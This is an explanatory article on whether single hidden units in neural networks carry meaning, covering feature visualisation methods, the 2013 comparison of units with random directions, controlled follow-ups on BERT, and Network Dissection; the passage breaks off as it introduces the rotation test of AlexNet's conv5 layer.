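# Do individual hidden units in neural networks carry meaning?

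## What is a hidden unit, and how are the inputs that excite it most found?

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object shown. Each layer consists of simple elements called units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. The rules for these computations are learned rather than written by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of connection strengths, called weights, until the outputs are correct.

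A network's designer decides what its input and output units stand for. An input unit might stand for a pixel, and an output unit for "ostrich". The hidden units between them represent neither the input nor the output, so they have no such labels. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) points out that nothing specifies what their values should be, even during training.

To find out what a hidden unit stands for, researchers have mostly borrowed a method from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call the images that excite a cell strongly its preferred stimuli. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the study of artificial units as the same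 technique, in which researchers find the inputs that excite a unit most and ask what those inputs have in common. The technique is much easier to use on an artificial network than on a cat, because the experimenter can read every unit exactly and present as many images as computing time allows.

The method assumes that a single unit is the right thing to look at. One could track endless other quantities in a layer the same way, and it takes a little geometry to see what they are.

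### Units, vectors and directions

In the simplest kind of layer, a unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Two common functions are the sigmoid, which maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the rectifier, which replaces negative sums with zero.

The activation vector $\phi(x)$ lists the values of all $n$ units in a layer for one input $x$, and can be treated as a point in an $n$-dimensional space. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier used in many of these experiments, has two hidden layers of 4,096 units each near its output, so each of those layers turns a photograph into a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

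The earlier layers of a convolutional network such as AlexNet apply the same detector at many places in the image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a variant of AlexNet whose fifth layer has 256 channels, each a 13 × 13 grid of values. The 169 values in a grid come from applying one set of weights at 169 positions. In such a layer, "a unit" usually means the whole channel.

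To read off unit number $i$, take the dot product of the activation vector with a basis vector $e_i$, a list that has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros everywhere else. (A dot product multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.) In the notation of Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*:

$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle = \phi_i(x)$$

Nothing forces anyone to use $e_i$. Any other list $v$ of $n$ weights will do, and gives a weighted mixture of units:

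$$\langle \phi(x), v \rangle = v_1\phi_1(x) + v_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + v_n\phi_n(x)$$

Such a $v$ is a direction in the layer's space. A single unit is the special case in which all the weight is on one coordinate, and the vectors $e_i$ together form the neuron basis. Since units and mixtures of units are both vectors in the same space, the online article *Feature Visualization* (2017) raises the question of whether the basis vectors should be any easier to interpret than the others.

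### What a rotation changes and what it keeps

This example uses a layer with only two units and four images of handwritten digits, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The columns for $v$ and $u$ give the positions of the same four points along two other directions.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ | Along $u = (-0.8, 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
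| a 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| a 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| a 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

For the 9, for example, the reading along $v$ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Both $v$ and $u$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so replacing the two units with $v$ and $u$ turns the axes by about 53 degrees and leaves the points where they are.

Rotating the axes preserves all the geometry. For example, the 0 and the 7 are √50 apart in both the unit columns and the $v$ and $u$ columns. The next layer could also compute the same scores from either pair of columns. If its weights on the units are (1, 2), the four images score 5, 10, 11 and 4. Rotating those weights with the axes gives (2.2, 0.4), and applying these to the readings along $v$ and $u$ produces the same four scores.

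Everything that depends on taking one axis at a time changes. The image that excites unit 1 most is the 0, and the one that excites unit 2 most is the 7, so someone might label the units "closed loop" and "slanting stem". The 9 has the highest reading along $v$, and the same person might label that direction "loop on a stem", which sounds no worse. Which readings are zero also changes. The image of the 0 excited unit 1 and left unit 2 silent, but it has sizeable readings along both new axes, and one of them is negative, which the output of a unit with a rectifier can never be.

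Every rotated set of axes holds exactly as much information as the units do, so the amount of information can't make the neuron basis special. If the units are special, it must be because of some property that rotation doesn't preserve.

### One cell or many

Neuroscientists and psychologists were arguing about what a single cell could represent long before anyone had a large trained network to examine. Some discussed the "grandmother cell", an informal name for a neuron that responds only to one particular person or thing. Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) came fairly close to that idea, proposing that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each matched to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word names. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local representations, in which one unit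 stands for one entity, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. It granted that the local scheme is easier to understand, but argued that the distributed one generalises automatically. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the weights from the units active for "chimpanzee", its expectation about gorillas and onions shifts too, because gorillas activate many of the same units. With one unit per animal, the new fact would apply only to chimpanzees unless the designer added a mechanism to spread it. Smolensky likewise held that a concept is spread over many units, each corresponding to a feature finer than the concepts people consciously use. Single units can still have meaning in a distributed scheme, and Hinton and colleagues describe an active unit as representing a "microfeature"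 of an item. Much of the dispute was therefore about how large or fine-grained a thing one unit stands for, and neither side had to take a view on whether the axes defined by single units are more meaningful than rotated ones.

### Four claims inside "this unit means X"

"Unit 151 is a face detector" can mean several different things, and researchers often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another, so it helps to name each one.

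- *Shared top stimuli.* The inputs that excite the unit most all have X in common.
- *Selectivity.* The unit responds to X and to little else. This is a claim about the whole range of inputs, including the many that excite the unit only moderately.
- *Effect.* The unit pushes the network toward outputs that have to do with X, so that changing the unit's value would change those outputs.
- *Recurrence.* If someone trains another network from different random starting weights, or with a different design, a unit for X turns up there as well.

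A description can fit the inputs that most excite a unit even if the unit also responds to other things. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose nine strongest training images were all human faces, but it also fired for a cat and for lions, so it was not selective for human faces. A unit could also be perfectly selective for faces and have little or no effect on the rest of the network, if the weights leading out of it were all close to zero. The face channel's effect is unclear, since its network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, none of which was "face". Yosinski and colleagues suggest that faces are useful partial information for recognising other things. That is plausible, but a collection of face pictures can't establish it, because it is a claim about the channel's effect on the network and the pictures only show what excites the channel.

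Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, measured how selective units are for medical diagnosis codes in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, here the records of emergency patients. For each pairing of a unit with a code, they calculated how much information the unit's value gives about whether a patient has the code, and what fraction of all units give at least as much. The unit's score for that code is the negative logarithm of this fraction, so a smaller fraction means a higher score. A unit's selectivity is the share of its total score, summed over all codes, that comes from a single code. A pure grandmother cell would have a selectivity of 1. Most units were not selective for any code, and the highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found moderately selective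 units but no grandmother cells. They acknowledge that selectivity is relative to the list of codes, since a unit may also respond to things that are not on the list.

Most work on single units has used a much simpler method than this, which is to look at the inputs that excite each unit most. There are two ways to find these inputs.

### Ranking real inputs

The older and more obvious way is to search a dataset.

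1. Choose a set of inputs $\mathcal{I}$ that the network did not see in training. Szegedy and colleagues used the test images of MNIST, a standard collection of small grey handwritten digits, and for AlexNet the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. Run every input through the network and record the unit's value. For a channel, a natural choice is the highest value anywhere in its grid.
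3. Sort the inputs by that value and keep the top few. Nine is a common number in work on photographs.
4. Display them side by side and look.

In symbols, the search is for

$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

together with the runners-up. To study a direction instead of a unit, replace $e_i$ by $v$ and change nothing else. The cost hardly changes either, since one pass over the dataset yields all the activation vectors, and ranking them along another direction takes only one more dot product per image.

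This method shows only real inputs, which is its main attraction but also the source of its drawbacks. The image that would excite the unit most may not be in the collection. Photographs also contain many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues note that if the top-ranked image shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

### Building an input from noise

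In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched for the inputs that most excite a unit by adjusting the pixels of an image, so they were not limited to images already collected. They named the technique activation maximisation. It uses the same calculus as training, but it changes the image and holds the weights fixed, rather than the other way round.

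1. Start from noise, with each pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and note the unit's activation $a(x)$.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient $\partial a / \partial x$, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter.
4. Move all the pixels a small step in that direction: $x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\, \partial a / \partial x$.
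5. Rescale the image so that its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) equals the average for real images in the dataset.
6. Repeat until the activation stops rising by much.

Step 5 prevents the procedure from raising the activation just by increasing the input's contrast. For example, before the nonlinear function, a first-layer unit's activation is $w \cdot x$ plus a constant, where $w$ is its list of weights, so doubling $x$ doubles the first term. If $x$ must have a fixed size $\rho$, the activation is highest when $x = \rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$, which is a picture of the unit's own weights. No such formula exists for deeper units, so the procedure increases their activation step by step.

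This kind of search can get stuck at a local maximum, so Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starting images for each unit. Their networks had three hidden layers and had learned without labels, some from 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits and others from 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits. They also fed the pattern built for each unit back into the network and recorded how strongly it excited every other unit. Each pattern mostly excited its own unit, which is modest evidence of selectivity, at least among the units of one layer.

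On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the climbs no longer converged on a single answer. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of larger images, and guessed that the method might have worked before only because digits and tiny patches are simple.

### Keeping the image recognisable

Full-size photographs raised a different problem. An image that size has so many pixels that gradient ascent can nearly always find a faint, high-frequency pattern that excites the unit very strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. Nguyen and colleagues show an image, made for AlexNet's "bell pepper" output, that the network classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person. Such an image is a correct answer to the question of what excites the unit most, but it doesn't help anyone work out a label for the unit.

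The remedy is to demand an image that both excites the unit and resembles a natural picture. One way is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that grows as the image gets less natural, which adds a second term to the step:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a}{\partial x} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies this to the output units of an image classifier. It starts from a blank image, penalizes the sum of squared pixel values, and adds the average training image back at the end. Yosinski and colleagues preferred to clean up the image directly between steps. They shrank all pixel values slightly to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating, blurred the image every few steps to remove high-frequency patterns, and suppressed pixels of small magnitude. Each of these techniques helped somewhat, and combining them helped more.

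Later work added stronger constraints. One method shifts, rotates or resizes the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes can build up. A more restrictive method uses a second network, a generator $G$, which has learned to produce realistic images from a code of 4,096 numbers. The search adjusts the code $h$ instead of the pixels to maximise $a(G(h))$, so it can only find images that the generator can produce. The results look far more like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts of the picture reflect the unit and which come from the generator. *Feature Visualization* raises this concern about all learned constraints.

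That article also places the two methods on one scale, ordered by the strength of the constraint. Unconstrained ascent, which produces static, is at one end. Dataset search is at the other, because its constraint is so strict that only existing photographs qualify. As the constraint tightens, the images look less strange and more natural, but it becomes harder to separate what drives the unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it (for example, a bird from the branch it sits on).

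With either method, the input that most excites a unit may also strongly excite other units. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the output unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope. An image that maximises it will probably also excite the "impala" unit strongly, since the animals look alike, and the impala unit may even reach a higher value. To find what sets the hartebeest unit apart, one must instead maximise its value relative to the rest of its layer.

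### From a row of digits to a label

Both procedures produce pictures, which a person then has to describe in words. How people do this rarely gets much attention.

One row of ten images that Szegedy and colleagues printed for a single unit of a digit classifier contains three 0s, five 5s and two 6s. The unit responds to three different digits, so it doesn't detect just one. All three curve round at the bottom, and the paper describes the unit as "sensitive to lower round stroke". That label is sensible, but it is still a hypothesis. The digits 3 and 8 normally curve round at the bottom too, yet the row contains neither. They may come just below the cut-off, or the unit may also depend on a feature that they lack. Knowing where 3s and 8s fall in the full ranking would help to decide between these explanations, but the row shows only ten images.

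Another row consists almost entirely of 2s, and its label gives two possibilities, "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". Because a 2 has both strokes, nearly every image in the row has both, and looking at the row can't show which one excites the unit. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to find or draw digits with one stroke and without the other.

Szegedy and colleagues accurately describe this method as visual inspection. The observer looks for a property the images share and writes it down. The observer doesn't score how well the label fits, consult a second observer, or count how many other labels would have fitted equally well. People are good at finding something that ten similar images share, so finding a label is rather weak evidence about the unit. The label carries weight only when the unit is compared with other units, with an untrained network, or with other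 directions in the same layer.

### The face and cat units of 2012

The best-known early result about single units, which did include some comparisons, came from a group largely from Google and Stanford. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), presented at a machine learning conference in 2012, reported a network in which one unit had come to respond to faces, although nobody had told the network what a face was. The group cites the grandmother cell as its inspiration and wanted to know whether such a specific detector could arise from unlabelled images alone.

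The training set was 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video, scaled to 200 × 200 pixels. The network had nine layers and about a billion adjustable weights, more than ten times as many as other large networks of the day, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network learned to compress each image and reconstruct it, with a penalty that kept most of its internal values small. An off-the-shelf face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 randomly sampled patches.

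To look for a face unit, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest assorted objects. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest values and measured how accurately each threshold separated faces from other objects. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. They then looked for the stimuli that most excited that unit, by ranking the test images and by optimising an image from scratch, and both methods yielded faces. The unit also kept responding when they shifted or resized faces or rotated them in depth. The same search on other test sets found a unit that detected cat faces with 74.8% accuracy and one that detected human bodies with 76.7% accuracy.

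The unit's score of 81.7% compares with 64.8% for answering "not a face" every time, since most of the test images are not faces. Le and colleagues also tried 100,000 random training patches as simple templates, and the best of them scored 74%. They picked the best unit and its threshold on the same images they used to score it, which inflates the score. This seems to account for only a couple of points, because the same search through an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, found a best unit at 67.0%. When they removed the images with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best unit fell to 72.5%, about the level of the simple templates, so the unit's success did depend on the network having seen faces.

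The face unit is still far from a grandmother cell, because a threshold with 81.7% accuracy misclassifies nearly 6,800 of the 37,000 images. Of the four claims, the experiment supports the one about shared top stimuli well and the one about selectivity in part. It did not test what the face unit contributes to the network's behavior, or whether a second training run would produce a similar unit.

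The face unit was also never compared with mixtures of units from the same top layer, only with templates applied to raw pixels, units in lower layers, units in untrained networks, and other learning methods. So the 81.7% could mean that training had aligned one unit with faces, or that the layer as a whole separated faces so well that a great many mixtures of its units would have scored about the same. Szegedy and colleagues compared mixtures with single units the following year and could see no difference, but they judged by eye and used other networks.

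## What did the 2013 comparison with random directions show?

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the images that most strongly activated single units, did the same for random mixtures of units, and compared the results by eye. The images found for each unit or mixture clearly had something in common, so the researchers concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures.

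"Intriguing properties of neural networks" questioned a habit left over from older computer vision systems. Engineers used to design image features by hand, and each feature, such as the amount of a particular colour in the picture, usually had an obvious meaning, so it made sense to examine them one at a time. Researchers kept doing this when networks began to learn their own features, although nobody had chosen the individual units to be readable.

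### The two searches

Both searches rank the same set of unseen images. The first finds the images with the highest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, the value of unit $i$, and the second finds those with the highest $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$, where $v$ is a random list of weights. Szegedy and colleagues ran both on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, using the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, and on AlexNet, using the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. For each network, they printed and individually labeled four rows of images for single units and four for random directions. The table lists the labels in printed order, so adjacent labels have no particular connection.

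| Network | Single unit | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | lower round stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| Digits | upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | lower left loop |
| Digits | left, upper round stroke | round top stroke |
| Digits | diagonal straight stroke | right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | white flowers | white, spread flowers |
| AlexNet | postures | white dogs |
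| AlexNet | round, spiky flowers | spread shapes |
| AlexNet | round green or yellow objects | dogs with brown heads |

Without the headings, it would be hard to tell the column of labels for units from the column for random directions. Among the digit labels, each column has one that joins two different strokes with an "or". Such a label is weak, because the more alternatives an observer allows, the easier it is to cover any ten images. If it had appeared only in the random-direction column, that would have been a hint that the units were cleaner.

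Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents. They also suggested that most of the semantic information lies in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units. They saw this as evidence against the idea that networks "disentangle" the factors behind an image by giving each factor its own coordinate.

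They supported the second step with an analogy to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a training procedure assigns to words. Mikolov and colleagues had recently shown that directions among these vectors capture relations between words. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". But a second training run can produce the same arrangement of words rotated to a different angle. The rotation changes the individual coordinates while preserving the relations, so the coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

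Word vectors have this freedom because common training methods use them only through dot products between a word's vector $w$ and a vector $c$ for its context. Applying a rotation $R$ to both leaves the dot product unchanged, $\langle Rw, Rc \rangle = \langle w, c \rangle$, so every rotated solution is exactly as good as the original. This argument carries over to a hidden layer only if the layer has the same freedom. A layer with a rectifier does not obviously have it, since the rectifier acts on one coordinate at a time, and rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. The analogy with word vectors is therefore weak evidence, and the case rests mainly on the rows of images.

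### How much can sixteen rows show?

Szegedy and colleagues judged both the units and the random directions by eye, without a score. They did not use raters who were blind to which rows came from units, and they did not report how many directions they tried or how many produced a sensible row. They said they had picked the printed examples of misclassified images strictly at random, but did not say the same of the rows. Their abstract mentions "various methods of unit analysis", but the section on units uses only one, looking at the top images.

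The most basic missing control was a row of images picked at random. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, prepared for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2014) saw this as a weakness of both the original claim about units and the critique. People are very good at finding links between unrelated objects, so they may read plenty of meaning into a random collection of the same size. If they do, neither the rows for units nor the rows for random directions show that those units or directions mean anything.

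Shalizi cites an experiment that suggests how strong this tendency is. In *Human Rademacher Complexity*, Zhu, Rogers and Gibson (2009) gave students a sheet of words or computer-generated shapes, each marked "A" or "B" at random, and three minutes to work out what the two categories were. With five items on the sheet, nine out of ten participants came up with a rule, for both words and shapes. One thought the word categories depended on whether a word contained the letter T, and another thought the shape categories depended on whether the shape "faces" downward. With 40 items, about half the participants said they believed the marks were random.

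These figures don't transfer directly to rows of digits, because finding a rule that separates two groups isn't quite the same task as finding a theme in one group. But a row of ten images is toward the short end of the range that Zhu and colleagues tested, and the observer can choose the theme after seeing the row.

Ryan Tibshirani, a member of Shalizi's audience, raised another possibility: the top-ranked images for a unit might be more "prototypical" than those for a random direction. Two rows of images can be equally easy to label and still differ in this way, and judging only whether the images in each row share something would miss the difference.

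### The same comparison with controls

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the comparison with the missing controls, though on a language model. They studied BERT, a network from Google that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and computed these vectors for 624,712 sentences from four collections of text. They then made three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top ten for a single unit of the final layer, the top ten for a random direction in the same layer, and ten picked at random. Two annotators looked at each set and noted any pattern, such as a shared topic or sentence structure. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

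| Kind of set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Shalizi's worry was partly right. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random sets. But the two annotators seldom both saw a pattern in the same random set, while they usually did for top-ranked sentences. The patterns in top-ranked sets also covered more of the ten sentences, averaging about 6.8 for units and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 in the random sets where annotators found a pattern. So the top-ranked sentences for a random direction do have something in common, and an overactive imagination can't be the main explanation for the patterns annotators saw in them.

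Like Szegedy and colleagues' comparison, the experiment found no clear advantage for units over random directions, but the evidence is weaker than the near-identical 80% and 82% suggest. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store features, point out that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. With only 25 and 33 sets, a rough calculation gives a 95% margin of error on the difference of about 20 percentage points either way, so units could be noticeably better or worse than random directions and still produce these results. The measure also leaves units little room to do better, because random directions already yield a recognisable pattern about four times out of five.

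Nobody trained or chose the random directions, so there is no reason to expect them to stand for anything. Yet the ten inputs that score highest along each one have something in common, which is odd.

### Why a random direction picks out images that belong together

A small calculation shows how this can happen. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and uses none of the 2013 paper's data.

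A hypothetical layer has 100 units, and its dataset has ten classes with 1,000 images each, roughly the make-up of the MNIST test set. Each class has a mean activation vector of length 20 that points in a random direction. An image's activation vector is its class mean plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so any two class means are about 28 apart. The noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of only 1, so the classes don't overlap, as in a layer that has learned to tell them apart perfectly.

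Now draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and rank all 10,000 images along it.

1. A typical coordinate of $v$ has size $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The reading of a class mean along $v$ is therefore a random number with a standard deviation of $20 \times 0.1 = 2$, centred on zero.
2. There are ten such readings, one per class. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and the second largest 1.00. So the two leading classes have means near 3.1 and 2.0 along $v$.
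3. Individual images scatter around their class mean with a standard deviation of 1. The top ten images turn out to be those above about 5.4. An image from the leading class gets there if its noise is at least 2.3, which happens about once in 100 images, or ten times in 1,000.
4. An image from the second class needs noise of at least 3.4. That happens about once in 3,000 images, so the class supplies roughly 0.3 of an image.

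Nearly all of the top ten therefore come from a single class, and anyone who looked at the row would find an obvious label for it, even though there is nothing special about $v$. The leading class is the one whose mean happened to land furthest along $v$, and its lead over the second class is modest. That lead becomes a ratio of about 30 to 1 at the top of the ranking because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly.

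These figures use average spacings, but the actual spacings vary from one direction to another. In about one direction in seven, the two leading class means lie within 0.2 of each other and the row of ten images splits six to four or more evenly, so the observer would want a label that joins both classes with "or". In a little over half of all directions, one class is expected to supply at least nine of the ten images.

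The evidence from BERT fits this account. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected that the patterns annotators found came from clusters of similar sentences rather than from the direction itself. To test this, they compared each top-ranked sentence's similarity to the other top-ranked sentences with its similarity to its nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. If the top ten are all part of one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the average score was 0.026 for sets in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the other sets. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are low, so clusters probably account for only some of the patterns.

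Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that outliers contributed to the patterns. In a set of Quora questions, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the units' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. A few extreme inputs can therefore appear repeatedly, whichever direction one examines. Outliers don't fully explain the patterns either, since the patterns persisted after they removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

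The arithmetic would differ for AlexNet, because ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 categories with only 50 images each. But many of the categories resemble one another. More than a tenth are dog breeds, which presumably sit close together in a late layer and act as one big cluster. Szegedy and colleagues printed four random directions for AlexNet, and two of them have dogs in their labels. This is about what one might expect if random directions tend to point toward large clusters, but four directions are far too few to test that.

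### Equal coherence, unequal selectivity

The same example shows why two directions can have equally coherent rows without being equally meaningful. We can see this by looking further down the ranking along $v$, for instance at everything above a threshold of 2.5, which is about halfway between the two leading class means.

| Class, ranked by its mean along $v$ | Mean | Images above 5.4 | Images above 2.5 |
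|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.1 | 10 | 720 |
| Second | 2.0 | 0.3 | 310 |
| Third | 1.3 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Other seven together | 0.8 or less | almost 0 | 55 |

Judged by its highest-scoring images, $v$ looks like a clean detector for the first class. At the lower threshold, it misses 280 of that class's 1,000 images and includes nearly 500 from other classes. The direction that points straight at the first class's mean separates the classes much better. Along it, the first class has a mean of 20, and the other nine classes are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 2, so a threshold of 10 separates them without error. Yet someone who looked only at the top ten images would see ten from the first class for this direction and nine or ten for $v$, and would give both the same label.

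The problem for the 2013 inference gets worse if each class mean lies exactly along the axis of its own unit instead of in a random direction. Class 1 then has its mean at 20 on unit 1 and zero elsewhere, class 2 at 20 on unit 2, and so on. Ten of the 100 units are now perfect detectors, close to the grandmother cells that Knauer and Rodner looked for and didn't find, so the unit axes in this layer are clearly meaningful. But the mean of class $k$ along a random direction $v$ is $20\,v_k$, which again has a standard deviation of 2. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and the random directions still yield rows that come almost entirely from one class.

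Random directions would give coherent rows both in a layer of perfect detectors and in a layer whose axes mean nothing, so an experimenter can't use such rows to tell which kind of layer it is. In the layer of perfect detectors, the whole space would also, in a sense, contain the semantic information, because a rotation never loses any, but it wouldn't follow that the individual units lack it. The stronger conclusion, that units are no different from random mixtures, needs evidence about selectivity or about the units' effect on the network's output, and Szegedy and colleagues measured neither.

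### What a row of similar images is worth

The 2013 comparison showed that coherent top stimuli alone cannot establish that a unit is special, because a random direction will often produce an equally coherent set. Before then, a researcher could print ten similar images under the heading "unit 151" and expect readers to accept that training had given the unit a meaning. The conclusion holds without blind raters or a large sample, as long as random directions produce such sets fairly often, and the controlled comparison on BERT found that they do. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still give the same warning about learned directions, which have replaced units in much of this research. They caution that a description based on top examples may reflect regularities in the examples, even when the direction is random.

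Shalizi thought that the critique, if correct, was "if anything a vindication" of the distributed representations of Hinton and colleagues, with no "white flower" cell in the network any more than there are grandmother cells in the brain. The rows of images don't support that conclusion, since they would look much the same with or without such cells. Testing whether units differ from random mixtures requires counting how often each kind of direction matches something definite, using a measure on which units could score higher. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reported informally that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units. It gave no figures and acknowledged that the random directions it displayed were hand-picked. In the same year, *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, took the 2013 claim as its default hypothesis and measured the difference. After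 a random rotation of one AlexNet layer, the layer's axes matched 80% fewer distinct visual concepts.

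## Do fewer units match concepts after the axes are rotated?

The 80% figure depends on Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method for deciding whether a unit matches a concept without asking a person to find a theme in a row of pictures. The method treats each unit of a convolutional network as a crude tool for outlining one kind of thing, such as every lamp or every patch of grass, and compares that outline with existing labels.

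### From an activation map to a score

The labels come from Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues merged from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

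For each unit $k$, the method works as follows.

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and record the unit's grid of values, its activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between the grid points.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked region $M_k(x)$ is the unit's outline.
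5. For every concept $c$, compare the marked regions with the labelled regions $L_c(x)$ by computing the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Give the unit the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04. Such a unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The numerator counts pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. Both sums leave out images with no label in the concept's category. Bau and colleagues scored a whole layer by counting the distinct concepts its units matched, which they called unique detectors.

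Step 2 includes activations ranked much lower than those in a row of top stimuli. With a 13 × 13 grid, 60,000 images have about ten million positions, and the unit exceeds its threshold at roughly 50,000 of them.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Three images of 100 pixels each test a unit against the concept "lamp".

| Image | Lamp pixels | Pixels the unit marks | In both | In at least one |
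|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 20 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| Office | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Beach at sunset | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 16 | 8 | 58 |

The score is 8/58, or about 0.14, so the unit would count as a lamp detector. On the bedroom alone, the score would be 8/22, or about 0.36. The overall score is lower because the unit missed the lamp in the office and gave a false alarm on the beach. Someone who looked only at the bedroom, because it activated the unit most, would not see either mistake.

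### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with paid online raters, using an AlexNet trained to classify photographs of places into 205 scene categories. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, describes the procedure. In an earlier study, people had written short phrases for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. The raters judged whether those phrases were valid, and they approved phrases for 194 of the 256 units in conv5, the network's fifth and last convolutional layer.

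For each of these 194 units, raters then looked at fifteen images with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. They didn't know whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied the phrase. They judged 71% of the method's labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human phrases. The gap was smaller for units that detect objects (75% against 90%) than for units that detect textures (39% against 96%). Raters also judged fewer of the method's labels descriptive in early layers, with only 37% in the first.

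So the method is a passable substitute for a human labeller in conv5. But the raters looked only at strong responses of single units, and random directions can also produce coherent sets of strong responses, so the check can't show whether the unit axes are special.

### Rotating conv5

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first, which was the default given the 2013 result, is that concepts lie along most directions in the layer's space, and units match concepts only because they are directions too. If so, a rotation should change which concepts the axes match but leave the number about the same. The second is that such matches are unusual, and that training has lined up the unit axes with concepts. In that case, the number should fall after a rotation.

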